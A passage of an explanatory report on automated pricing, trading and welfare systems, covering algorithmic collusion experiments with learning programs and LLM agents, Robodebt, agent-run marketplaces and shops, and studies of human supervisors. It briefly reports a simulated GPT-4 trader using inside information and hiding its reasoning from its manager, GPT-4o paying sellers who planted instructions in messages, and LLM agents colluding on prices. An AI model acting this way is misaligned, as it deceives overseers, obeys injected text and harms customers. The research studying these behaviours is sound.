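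Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby, and in two-station markets only where both stations had the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations respond to demand or save on staff time, stations without nearby competitors should have gained too. Margins also took about a year to rise, which would make sense if the programs, or the people setting them, gradually learned that price cuts were unprofitable. Simple learning programs have reached high prices this way in laboratory markets.

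One weakness of the method is that a new manager or a change of strategy might produce the same breaks as new software. Another is that if a brand changed its pricing policy nationally when it introduced the software, the instrument could not separate the two effects. Neither problem easily explains why margins rose only when the second station also adopted the software. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company had broken competition law, and the law may not apply if two programs arrive at high prices without an agreement between their owners.

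The German study is stronger evidence about automation than the Zillow and RealPage cases because it includes thousands of stations that nobody had complained about.

### Robodebt: a false debt by arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple division and used no AI. The Department of Human Services started it in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed annual income. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the system spread the annual figure evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

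For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all, and claim benefits only in the other half, when she earns nothing. If the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400, she is entitled to the full A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she claims. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$200. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$3,900. The same averaging would entitle her to A$200 in each fortnight she worked, but she made no claim then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

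Averaging works only for people with steady earnings all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings were unlikely for students and anyone without standard full-time hours. Many people on benefits are in that position. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor consistent with the law on calculating income.

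Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was a reason for an officer to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. The department opened about 20,000 of these reviews a year. The new system removed the officer's inquiries from most cases and, at its peak, sent about 20,000 letters a week. Usually no officer checked the result before the letter went out, so this was not automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's answer too readily.

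The work of checking debts shifted to the recipients. Someone who disputed a debt often had to find bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department could legally demand the same records from employers and banks, but it left recipients to get them without that power, even though a former employer might have closed. A recipient who did not reply could be given a debt based on averaging alone.

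### Why the warnings took so long

Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal to ministers left out this advice. The scheme was attracting heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA.

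In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It dropped those debts but went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not know that someone in their position had won. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, also examined the scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether it was legal. Barnoldlaw's blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the inquiry later severely criticised the Ombudsman's office.

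The government also had financial and political reasons not to stop Robodebt. The scheme was a budget measure, so ending it meant giving up savings that ministers had already announced. A summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet records the commission's view that politicians shape attitudes to people on benefits and should stop setting taxpayers against them. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, remarked on how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

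Recipients eventually challenged the debts in the Federal Court, where the government could not end the matter by dropping one debt. In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded Deanna Amato's case. In 2021, a judge approving a settlement found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

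### Who could see it, and who could stop it

| Case | Who could see the problem | Who could contest it | Who stood to gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Zillow, in its own accounts | Zillow's managers and shareholders | Zillow |
| RealPage | RealPage and its customers; each tenant saw only one rent | Tenants and governments, through the courts | Tenants |
| German petrol | Researchers, from public price records | Competition authorities, if they could show an agreement | Drivers |
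| Robodebt | Each recipient, about one debt; government lawyers, about all of them | Recipients, one at a time until 2019 | Recipients |

At Zillow, the same people could see the loss, had the authority to end it and gained by doing so. Robodebt's recipients knew their own earnings better than anyone, but each saw only one debt and could get only that one cancelled. Tenants and drivers were in an even worse position, because an inflated price looks the same as a fair one. The effect on German fuel prices was discovered only because the law required stations to publish them.

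Asking whether a more accurate program would have prevented the harm helps separate faults in the software from decisions by managers. At Zillow, a more accurate program would have helped, but it could not have protected the company from managers who added 7% to its forecasts. With rents, a more accurate program might have found the most profitable joint price sooner, and the harm that the Justice Department alleged came from the decision to pool competitors' secrets. The petrol stations are the hardest case, because the software may have worked perfectly and the managers may have intended only to raise profits.

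Robodebt's software calculated correctly, but managers and ministers had decided to treat an income average as proof of a debt and to send the letter without having an officer check it. A lawful scheme was possible in 2015, but an officer would have had to obtain the payslips in each disputed case, and the government automated in large part to avoid that cost.

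## Experiments with trading algorithms and AI agents

In a simulated market, a researcher can make one seller cut its price to see how a rival reacts, which she can't do with real petrol stations in Germany. She can also run the same market a thousand times with different programs. Economists have used such markets mainly to find out whether programs keep prices high even when they aren't instructed to cooperate. More recent experiments also test whether AI agents start runs on a fund, and how well they buy, sell and manage a shop.

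### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices for competing firms. Each firm's product costs $1 to make. The products differ slightly, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. In every period, the programs simultaneously choose from the same 15 prices. They start with no information about the market and cannot communicate.

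The programs use Q-learning, which extends the simple rule for learning from profit in two ways. It keeps a separate estimate for each price in each situation, and here the situation is the pair of prices that the firms charged in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, each program has 3,375 estimates to learn. Q-learning also takes account of future profit:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

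The number δ sets how much future profit counts. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, so a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents now. Suppose a program earns $32 a period at a high price, which is worth $640 in total if it continues forever. A price cut would earn $35 at once. But if the cut starts a price war, and the program's highest estimate for any price during the war is $610, its estimate for cutting moves towards 35 + 0.95 × 610, or about $615. This is less than $640, so the program comes to choose the high price. It learns this by trying random prices, very often at first and then less and less.

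The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

Here π is a firm's average profit once the programs' behavior has stabilized. The competitive profit, πN, is what each firm earns when neither could earn more by changing its own price for one period. The monopoly profit, πM, is what each would earn if one owner set both prices. With 100 potential customers, competing firms charge about $1.47 and earn $22.29 each, while a monopolist would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 from each product. A profit of $28.02 is halfway between these two profits, so it gives a Δ of 50%.

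| Simulated market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, demand varies a lot at random | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Two firms that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory of past actions restricted their output even more than programs with a memory. A program that can't remember its rival's actions can't punish them, so the memoryless programs' results look more like a failure to learn than collusion.

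Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until their programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both had settled at $1.78, where each earns about $32. Cutting to $1.58 raises the first program's profit to about $35. In the next period, its rival lowers its price by 13%, to about $1.55, and the first program, setting its own price again, charges about the same. Both now earn about $25, and prices usually take five to seven periods to recover. The cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs went below the cut price, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to where they started. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, prices fell nearly to the competitive level.

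### Learning time and the choice of program

In a typical version of the experiment, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need eight years, and would charge customers random prices for much of that time. Margins at German petrol stations rose within about a year of adopting pricing algorithms. Even with hourly price changes, a year is far too little time for programs of this kind to settle if they start untrained.

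Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by giving trained programs new rivals. Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had found its own way of coordinating, but the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. Financial markets are also much faster than shops, so millions of interactions could happen within days.

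Newer learning methods also need less training to reach high prices. Q-learning updates one estimate at a time, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reviews several experiments with such methods, including one by Frick that reached high prices after much shorter training.

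The choice of program remains a more serious objection. Both firms in the main experiment use the same one, which may make coordination easier, and small changes in design can greatly affect the results. For example, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that outcomes could change substantially when Q-learning programs started with the information that higher prices reduce sales. A firm would probably give its program that information.

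### Language models as price setters

A language model needs no training period in the market, because its developer has already trained it on other material. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two agents based on GPT-4 in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 periods. The agents saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with their own sales and profits, and left notes for themselves for the next period. The instructions asked for high long-run profit and did not mention collusion or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

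The researchers compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. One told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents with the first set earned close to monopoly profits. Those with the second charged $1.69 on average and earned $28.62, which gives a Δ of about 55%. The reminder changed GPT-4's behaviour without giving it new information, since the model already answered that lower prices sell more whenever the researchers asked.

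When the two firms used different instructions, the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more than its rival. This doesn't establish that a firm would gain by choosing the more competitive wording, because the firm might have earned more if both agents had kept prices high.

Fish and colleagues also ran 12 sessions in which they told the agents that earlier profit was better than later profit. In theory, a firm that cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut its rival today, but the average price stayed at about $1.69. The agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. An instruction can therefore fail for reasons that economic theory would not lead its author to expect.

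*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that high prices were harder to sustain when one agent took future profit into account and the other considered only the current period. Real sellers differ in this way too, so experiments with identical agents may exaggerate the risk of collusion.

Fish and colleagues repeated their main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. With the instruction to protect profitability, the average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, giving a Δ of 43%. This was lower than GPT-4 reached with the same instruction but still well above zero. The effect also appeared in simulated auctions with two GPT-4 bidders. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions stressed that low bids save money, compared with 0.6% when they stressed that high bids win.

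### Whether anyone enforces the high prices

Fish and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their agents avoid price cuts because they expect retaliation. First, they reset some sessions and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents, and one about undercutting lowered it by the same amount. Second, agents tended to charge less after the rival had charged less.

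The second finding is weaker than it looks. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a firm that doesn't want to punish anyone will also lower its price when a rival does, to keep its customers. In this market, the most profitable response to a 10-cent cut is a cut of about 3 or 4 cents. In the data from Fish and colleagues, a 10-cent difference in the rival's price was associated with a difference of about 1 cent in the agent's next price, even under the instruction that produced the highest prices. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a 1-cent response is too small to suggest a price war.

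Tran and Yu tested for enforcement directly. They made two copies of a running market, forced one agent in one copy to cut its price, and compared how its rival behaved in each. Both copies used the same random numbers, so the price cut caused most of any difference in the rival's behavior. They tested Q-learning programs, GPT-5.2 and the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained against three kinds of rival.

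| Agent, paired with a copy of itself | Δ | Rival's response to a 10-cent cut | Does cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 86% | 13 cents | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 10% | None | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 96% | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | 96% | 10 cents | Not if the cut is large |
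| GPT-5.2, with no extra training | 27% | 10 cents | Unclear |

Two of the trained agents earn the same near-monopoly profit for different reasons. An agent trained against a rival that copies its price learns that price cuts are unprofitable, but it doesn't learn to retaliate. A pair of such agents keeps prices high only because neither tries a cut, and a newcomer that undercut them would make money. An agent trained against an undercutting rival matches the cuts, so it can enforce the high price, although it clearly did so in only four of nine training runs. While customers pay the same in both markets, a competition authority could hope that a new entrant would break up the first arrangement, but probably not the second.

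Only one of nine untrained language models, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts in the pricing game, and only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Some of the other models seem to have fixed on particular numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, which is economically no different from changing the currency, one model moved from far above the monopoly price to roughly that price.

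Fish and colleagues showed that an agent's written plan can influence its next price. But the plan can still be a poor description of how the agent would respond to a rival that undercuts it, since most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. The Brussels Times reports that Christine Lagarde cited a more troubling case, in which a simulated trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. She was apparently referring to Apollo Research's 2023 test of GPT-4.

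### Traders that hold back

Informed traders in a financial market can earn more by cooperating to trade less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its current price. The more they buy, the more the price rises, because dealers infer that someone has good news about the share. In the Kyle model, a standard model of such markets, competing traders might each buy 71 shares, push the price up by 67 cents on average, and earn about $24 each. If each bought only 53, the price would rise by 50 cents and each would earn about $27. Other investors would then see a price that reflects only half of the news instead of two-thirds.

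Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders in a model of this kind with programs that learn from reward. Without communicating, the programs learned to earn more than traders would under competition, and prices became less informative. The researchers identified two mechanisms behind these results.

The first resembles the price wars in Calvano's market. Each program trades cautiously until the price moves more than it should, which suggests that another program has cheated, and then trades aggressively. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs can't distinguish cheating from random price moves. It also requires many investors who trade without regard to information.

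In the second mechanism, the programs can all end up trading cautiously without any threat, if each one overreacts to a loss. Suppose a cautious order always earns $25, while an aggressive one earns $100 half the time and loses $40 the other half, for an average of $30. A program that correctly values the aggressive order at $30 and has α = 0.1 will lower its estimate to $23 after one loss. It then switches to cautious orders, and because it seldom places an aggressive one again, it may never correct the estimate.

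Similar programs run by Tran and Yu went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading. But when the researchers forced one program to place an aggressive order, its rival did not respond, and the order earned an extra 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. The effect disappeared when the programs could also learn from orders they had not placed. With very little random trading, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. These results support the second mechanism more than the first, though Tran and Yu's market may not have met every condition the first requires.

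Language models behaved differently from one another in the same trading game. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level, while the smaller GPT-5.4-nano traded even less than a cartel would. As with pricing, one model's behavior is a poor predictor of another's.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. The objection is persuasive for the second mechanism, which also falls outside Calvano's definition of collusion because it includes no punishment. But other investors still face less accurate prices. A shared mistake may also be harder to remove than a cartel, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that agents with the same underlying model may share their errors.

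### A fund that investors can run from

The same learning mistake can produce a run on a fund. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) is an interview with Sophia Kazinnik about an experiment in which AI agents invest in a mutual fund. Each agent can take a certain payment now or stay for a possibly larger one later. Every early withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a cost, which reduces what remains for those who stay, much as in a bank run. Kazinnik and her co-author measured fragility by how many agents left when the fund's investments were sound enough to justify staying.

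Q-learning agents withdrew from the fund too often, especially when its prospects were uncertain. Economic theory predicted that this uncertainty would make no difference. Kazinnik explains that staying sometimes paid nothing, and the programs wrongly learned from this that staying was bad. In the trading experiment, a similar error raised the programs' profits by making them too cautious to exploit their information, but here the caution led them to pull money out of a sound fund.

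Agents based on language models read a description of the game and reasoned about what to do. Their choices were closer to what theory recommends, and withdrawals rose smoothly as the fund's assets became harder to sell. Agents facing the same situation also disagreed more about whether to withdraw, because each formed its own expectation of what the others would do.

Danielsson fears that AI systems will all run together. In this experiment, whether they did depended on the type of AI, even though the economic conditions were the same. The experiment compared two kinds of AI, so it does not show whether AI is steadier than people. Kazinnik did not name the language models in the interview or say how large the differences were. How much the agents disagree may also depend on how much they know. She recommends giving language models clear and consistent information, which makes them more predictable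 but would probably also make them more alike. That helps when the information is right, but a clear but false report could make them all run.

An investor in this game has only two choices. Project Logos, in which the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements simulate AI agents as portfolio managers, is closer to real fund management. Portfolio managers decide what to hold as well as when to sell, so such a simulation could show whether agents crowd into the same assets long before any of them sells.

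### Marketplaces and shops run by agents

In a more realistic market, agents also have to find sellers, compare offers and recognise fraud. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulation from 2025, had 100 customer agents order meals or hire tradespeople from 300 business agents. The customers used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. With good search results, the best models made nearly optimal purchases. But they tended to take the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. Longer lists of search results made outcomes worse.

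This bias would not average out across thousands of shoppers, because all of them are biased in the same direction. Businesses would then have a reason to spend money on fast replies instead of better meals. Resistance to dishonest sellers varied much more between models. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood nearly all the tricks the researchers tried, while GPT-4o sent its payments to businesses that had planted instructions in their messages.

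In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, and people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts, it sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

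In a second phase later in 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave the agent better tools, and added a second agent as its manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Much of the improvement seems to have come from routine procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The manager was less useful because it approved most of the requests for lenient treatment that it should have resisted. Both agents ran on Claude, so they probably shared some weaknesses. Staff could still persuade the first agent to agree to bad ideas, including an onion contract that US law would have prohibited.

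Project Vend had no comparison shop with a human manager, and customers enjoyed trying to fool the agent, so it is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes an agent makes than about how profitably one could run an ordinary shop. Better models and tools also don't remove every danger, since a more capable agent may be better at fixing prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, published with its results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which competing agents could communicate and used this to collude. The Bank of England wrote in November 2026 that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

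### From a simulated market to a real one

Simulations can establish mechanisms, but not how often those mechanisms operate in real markets. Running 10,000 sessions instead of 1,000 would reduce the statistical error in Calvano's 85% figure by about two-thirds, but it would not show how many markets resemble the simulation.

Suppose prices rise only in markets where the main sellers all use learning programs, there are few other sellers, and new ones rarely enter. If 20%, 30% and 50% of markets meet these conditions independently, prices rise in 3% of markets. If the shares are 60%, 60% and 80%, prices rise in 29%. The same laboratory result is consistent with both figures. Some evidence on how common these conditions are is beginning to appear. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010.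 But researchers can't tell from job advertisements which programs firms use, or whether their rivals use similar ones.

The experiments also leave out some complications of real markets. Calvano and colleagues varied most features of their market one at a time and did not include lasting changes in one firm's costs. If a rival cuts its price because its costs have fallen, a program that treats the cut as cheating may start a price war that benefits only customers. Nobody knows yet whether programs would learn to tell such cuts from cheating.

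A competition authority can investigate two firms it suspects of collusion without knowing how common algorithmic collusion is. Calvano and colleagues suggest that it could demand the firms' pricing programs and test them in a close copy of their market, which it could never do with human managers. If the firms used language models, the authority would also need the exact version and instructions each firm had used, because a reminder that low prices sell more was enough to change the prices GPT-4 set.

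## Studies of people supervising automated systems

Firms usually put a person in charge of the programs that set their prices or place their orders. That person has to notice when the program is wrong and do its work if it stops. In experiments, supervisors often accept the software's mistakes, but they also overrule it when it is right. The evidence that they lose the skill to take over is more mixed, and most of it comes from aviation and medicine.

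### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each to decide which applicants for a software engineering job deserved an interview. Each recruiter read 44 applications and had to pick every candidate above a certain level of mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew which candidates qualified. He paid the recruiters their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus an accuracy bonus of up to $20.

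He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

| AI | Correct decisions | Average time per application |
|---|---|---|
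| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua had predicted that a better AI could lead to worse decisions, because paying attention takes effort. A recruiter, like the lender deciding whether to check loans, stops checking once errors are rare enough. Suppose a careful check always gives the right answer but is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A recruiter whose AI is 75% accurate will check and always be right, while one whose AI is 85% accurate will trust it and be right 85% of the time.

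The experiment supports only part of this theory. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other groups. But those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI did not clearly make recruiters lazier. The 75% group's one-point lead over the 85% group in correct decisions could easily be chance. The lead was clearer when Dell'Acqua also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, but that result was of borderline statistical significance.

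Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs differently in words as well as numbers. They said the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the accuracy figures on recruiters' care from the effect of the wording. Collins also quotes Ethan Mollick's popular account of the experiment in *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with none. In Dell'Acqua's results they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

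### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Other studies show more clearly that wrong advice misleads people. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from several fields. In the experiments on medical software that it pooled, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26% compared with no advice. At that rate, doctors who would misjudge 20 of 100 difficult cases on their own would misjudge about 25 if they received wrong advice on all 100. Most of the research still found that such software improved decisions overall, because its advice was usually right.

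Dell'Acqua's recruiters often made the opposite mistake and overruled the AI when it was right. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI scored 74%, so they must have overturned at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100 applications. Recruiters with the perfect AI had been told it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

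Putting experienced staff in charge may not solve the problem. The perfect AI raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points among recruiters with little experience, but only 11 among those with a lot. With the 75% AI, the experienced recruiters gained 3 points and the others gained almost nothing. The groups were small, so these differences are only suggestive, but they fit Dell'Acqua's view that experts are more likely to depart from the AI's advice, which helps when the AI is weak but does harm when it is strong.

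*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and pass the rest to people along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from the cases the AI decided alone.

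### Average accuracy and rare failures

Removing human supervisors can raise average accuracy while also removing the only protection against a rare disaster. Suppose a wholesaler's AI makes 100 purchasing decisions a day, and each mistake costs £50. If error rates match those in the recruiter experiment, there are 15 mistakes a day when the AI works alone and 26 when a supervisor can overrule it. Over 1,000 working days, the supervisor adds 11,000 mistakes, which cost £550,000.

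But suppose that once in those 1,000 days the AI mistakes single bottles for crates and orders far too much of everything. The supervisor is worth having if she prevents a loss of more than £550,000 that day. If she has only an even chance of noticing in time, the loss would have to exceed £1.1 million. For a firm that can return unwanted goods, the supervisor probably costs more than she saves. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, so a supervisor who could have stopped its program promptly would have been worth having even if she had made many small mistakes.

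Experiments that measure average accuracy can't settle this question because they rarely include a disaster. Dell'Acqua's main results come from 5,184 decisions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. If it appeared once, researchers would see only how one person reacted.

A firm could let the AI decide ordinary cases and leave emergencies to the supervisor, but she would then get too little practice to handle them well, as Bainbridge warned.

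### Pilots who could fly but lost track

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the steering guidance switched off.

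The pilots' skill at controlling the aircraft had declined a little but was mostly intact. As they approached the airport area without either system, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. In another test, they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the computer that normally follows the route. They had all trained on this equipment but had not practised with it recently.

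| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio station | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the station | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

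Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Nearly all could still work the equipment, but many failed to check where they were and what they had to do next. Four did not descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that normally report instrument faults, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. Despite noticing the problem, 12 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. FirstEnergy's operators similarly kept trusting their display in 2003 after callers had contradicted it. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off.

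About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work and so lost the habit of doing it themselves. Another possible explanation is that weaker navigators daydream more.

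The study didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so it shows what they could no longer do well but cannot prove that automation was the cause. A 1971 experiment makes forgetting a likely explanation. Pilots trained until they were proficient, went four months without flying and were then tested again. They still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of where they were had deteriorated.

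If the same is true in a bank, a drill in which an employee only sends one payment by hand would test the skill that lasts longest. It would not show whether she could work out which payments had already gone out and which should go next.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, to find and remove growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others, following a random schedule.

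The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

This before-and-after design does not show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they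 had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Both figures could have fallen because patients or workload changed, or because doctors had become less watchful whether or not the AI was on. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so doctors were probably not missing many more of the most dangerous growths.

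*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. More recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

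| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with experience of more than 1,000 examinations | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. But the experienced doctors' results are also consistent with a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the trial doesn't rule out deskilling. The less experienced doctors had months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

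The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less able. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result "a reassuring signal", but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

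If the Polish decline is real, it could also distort measurements of AI's benefits. After the system arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was still 3.1 points below the 28.4% they had found before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues warn that earlier trials may have exaggerated the value of AI in this way. A bank could make the same mistake if it compared its credit model with loan officers who had already spent a year relying on the model.

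### From cockpits and clinics to markets

These studies are of limited use to a trading firm because automated systems can trade too fast for a person to approve each trade. The recruiters took 20 or 30 seconds over each application, while Knight Capital's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second. The recruiter experiment is a better guide to lending, hiring and purchasing, where a person can look at individual cases. On a trading desk, the supervisor watches totals and decides whether to stop everything, so the pilots with faulty instruments are probably a closer comparison.

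Feedback is also slower and noisier in markets. A pilot who drifts off course can find out within minutes, but a lender may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake. Even with a good measure of success, Budzyń and colleagues needed 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of about a fifth. If a trader beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would take 36 years of results to distinguish her skill from luck with reasonable confidence. Her employer therefore could not tell from her profits if she came to rely on software and lost half her skill.

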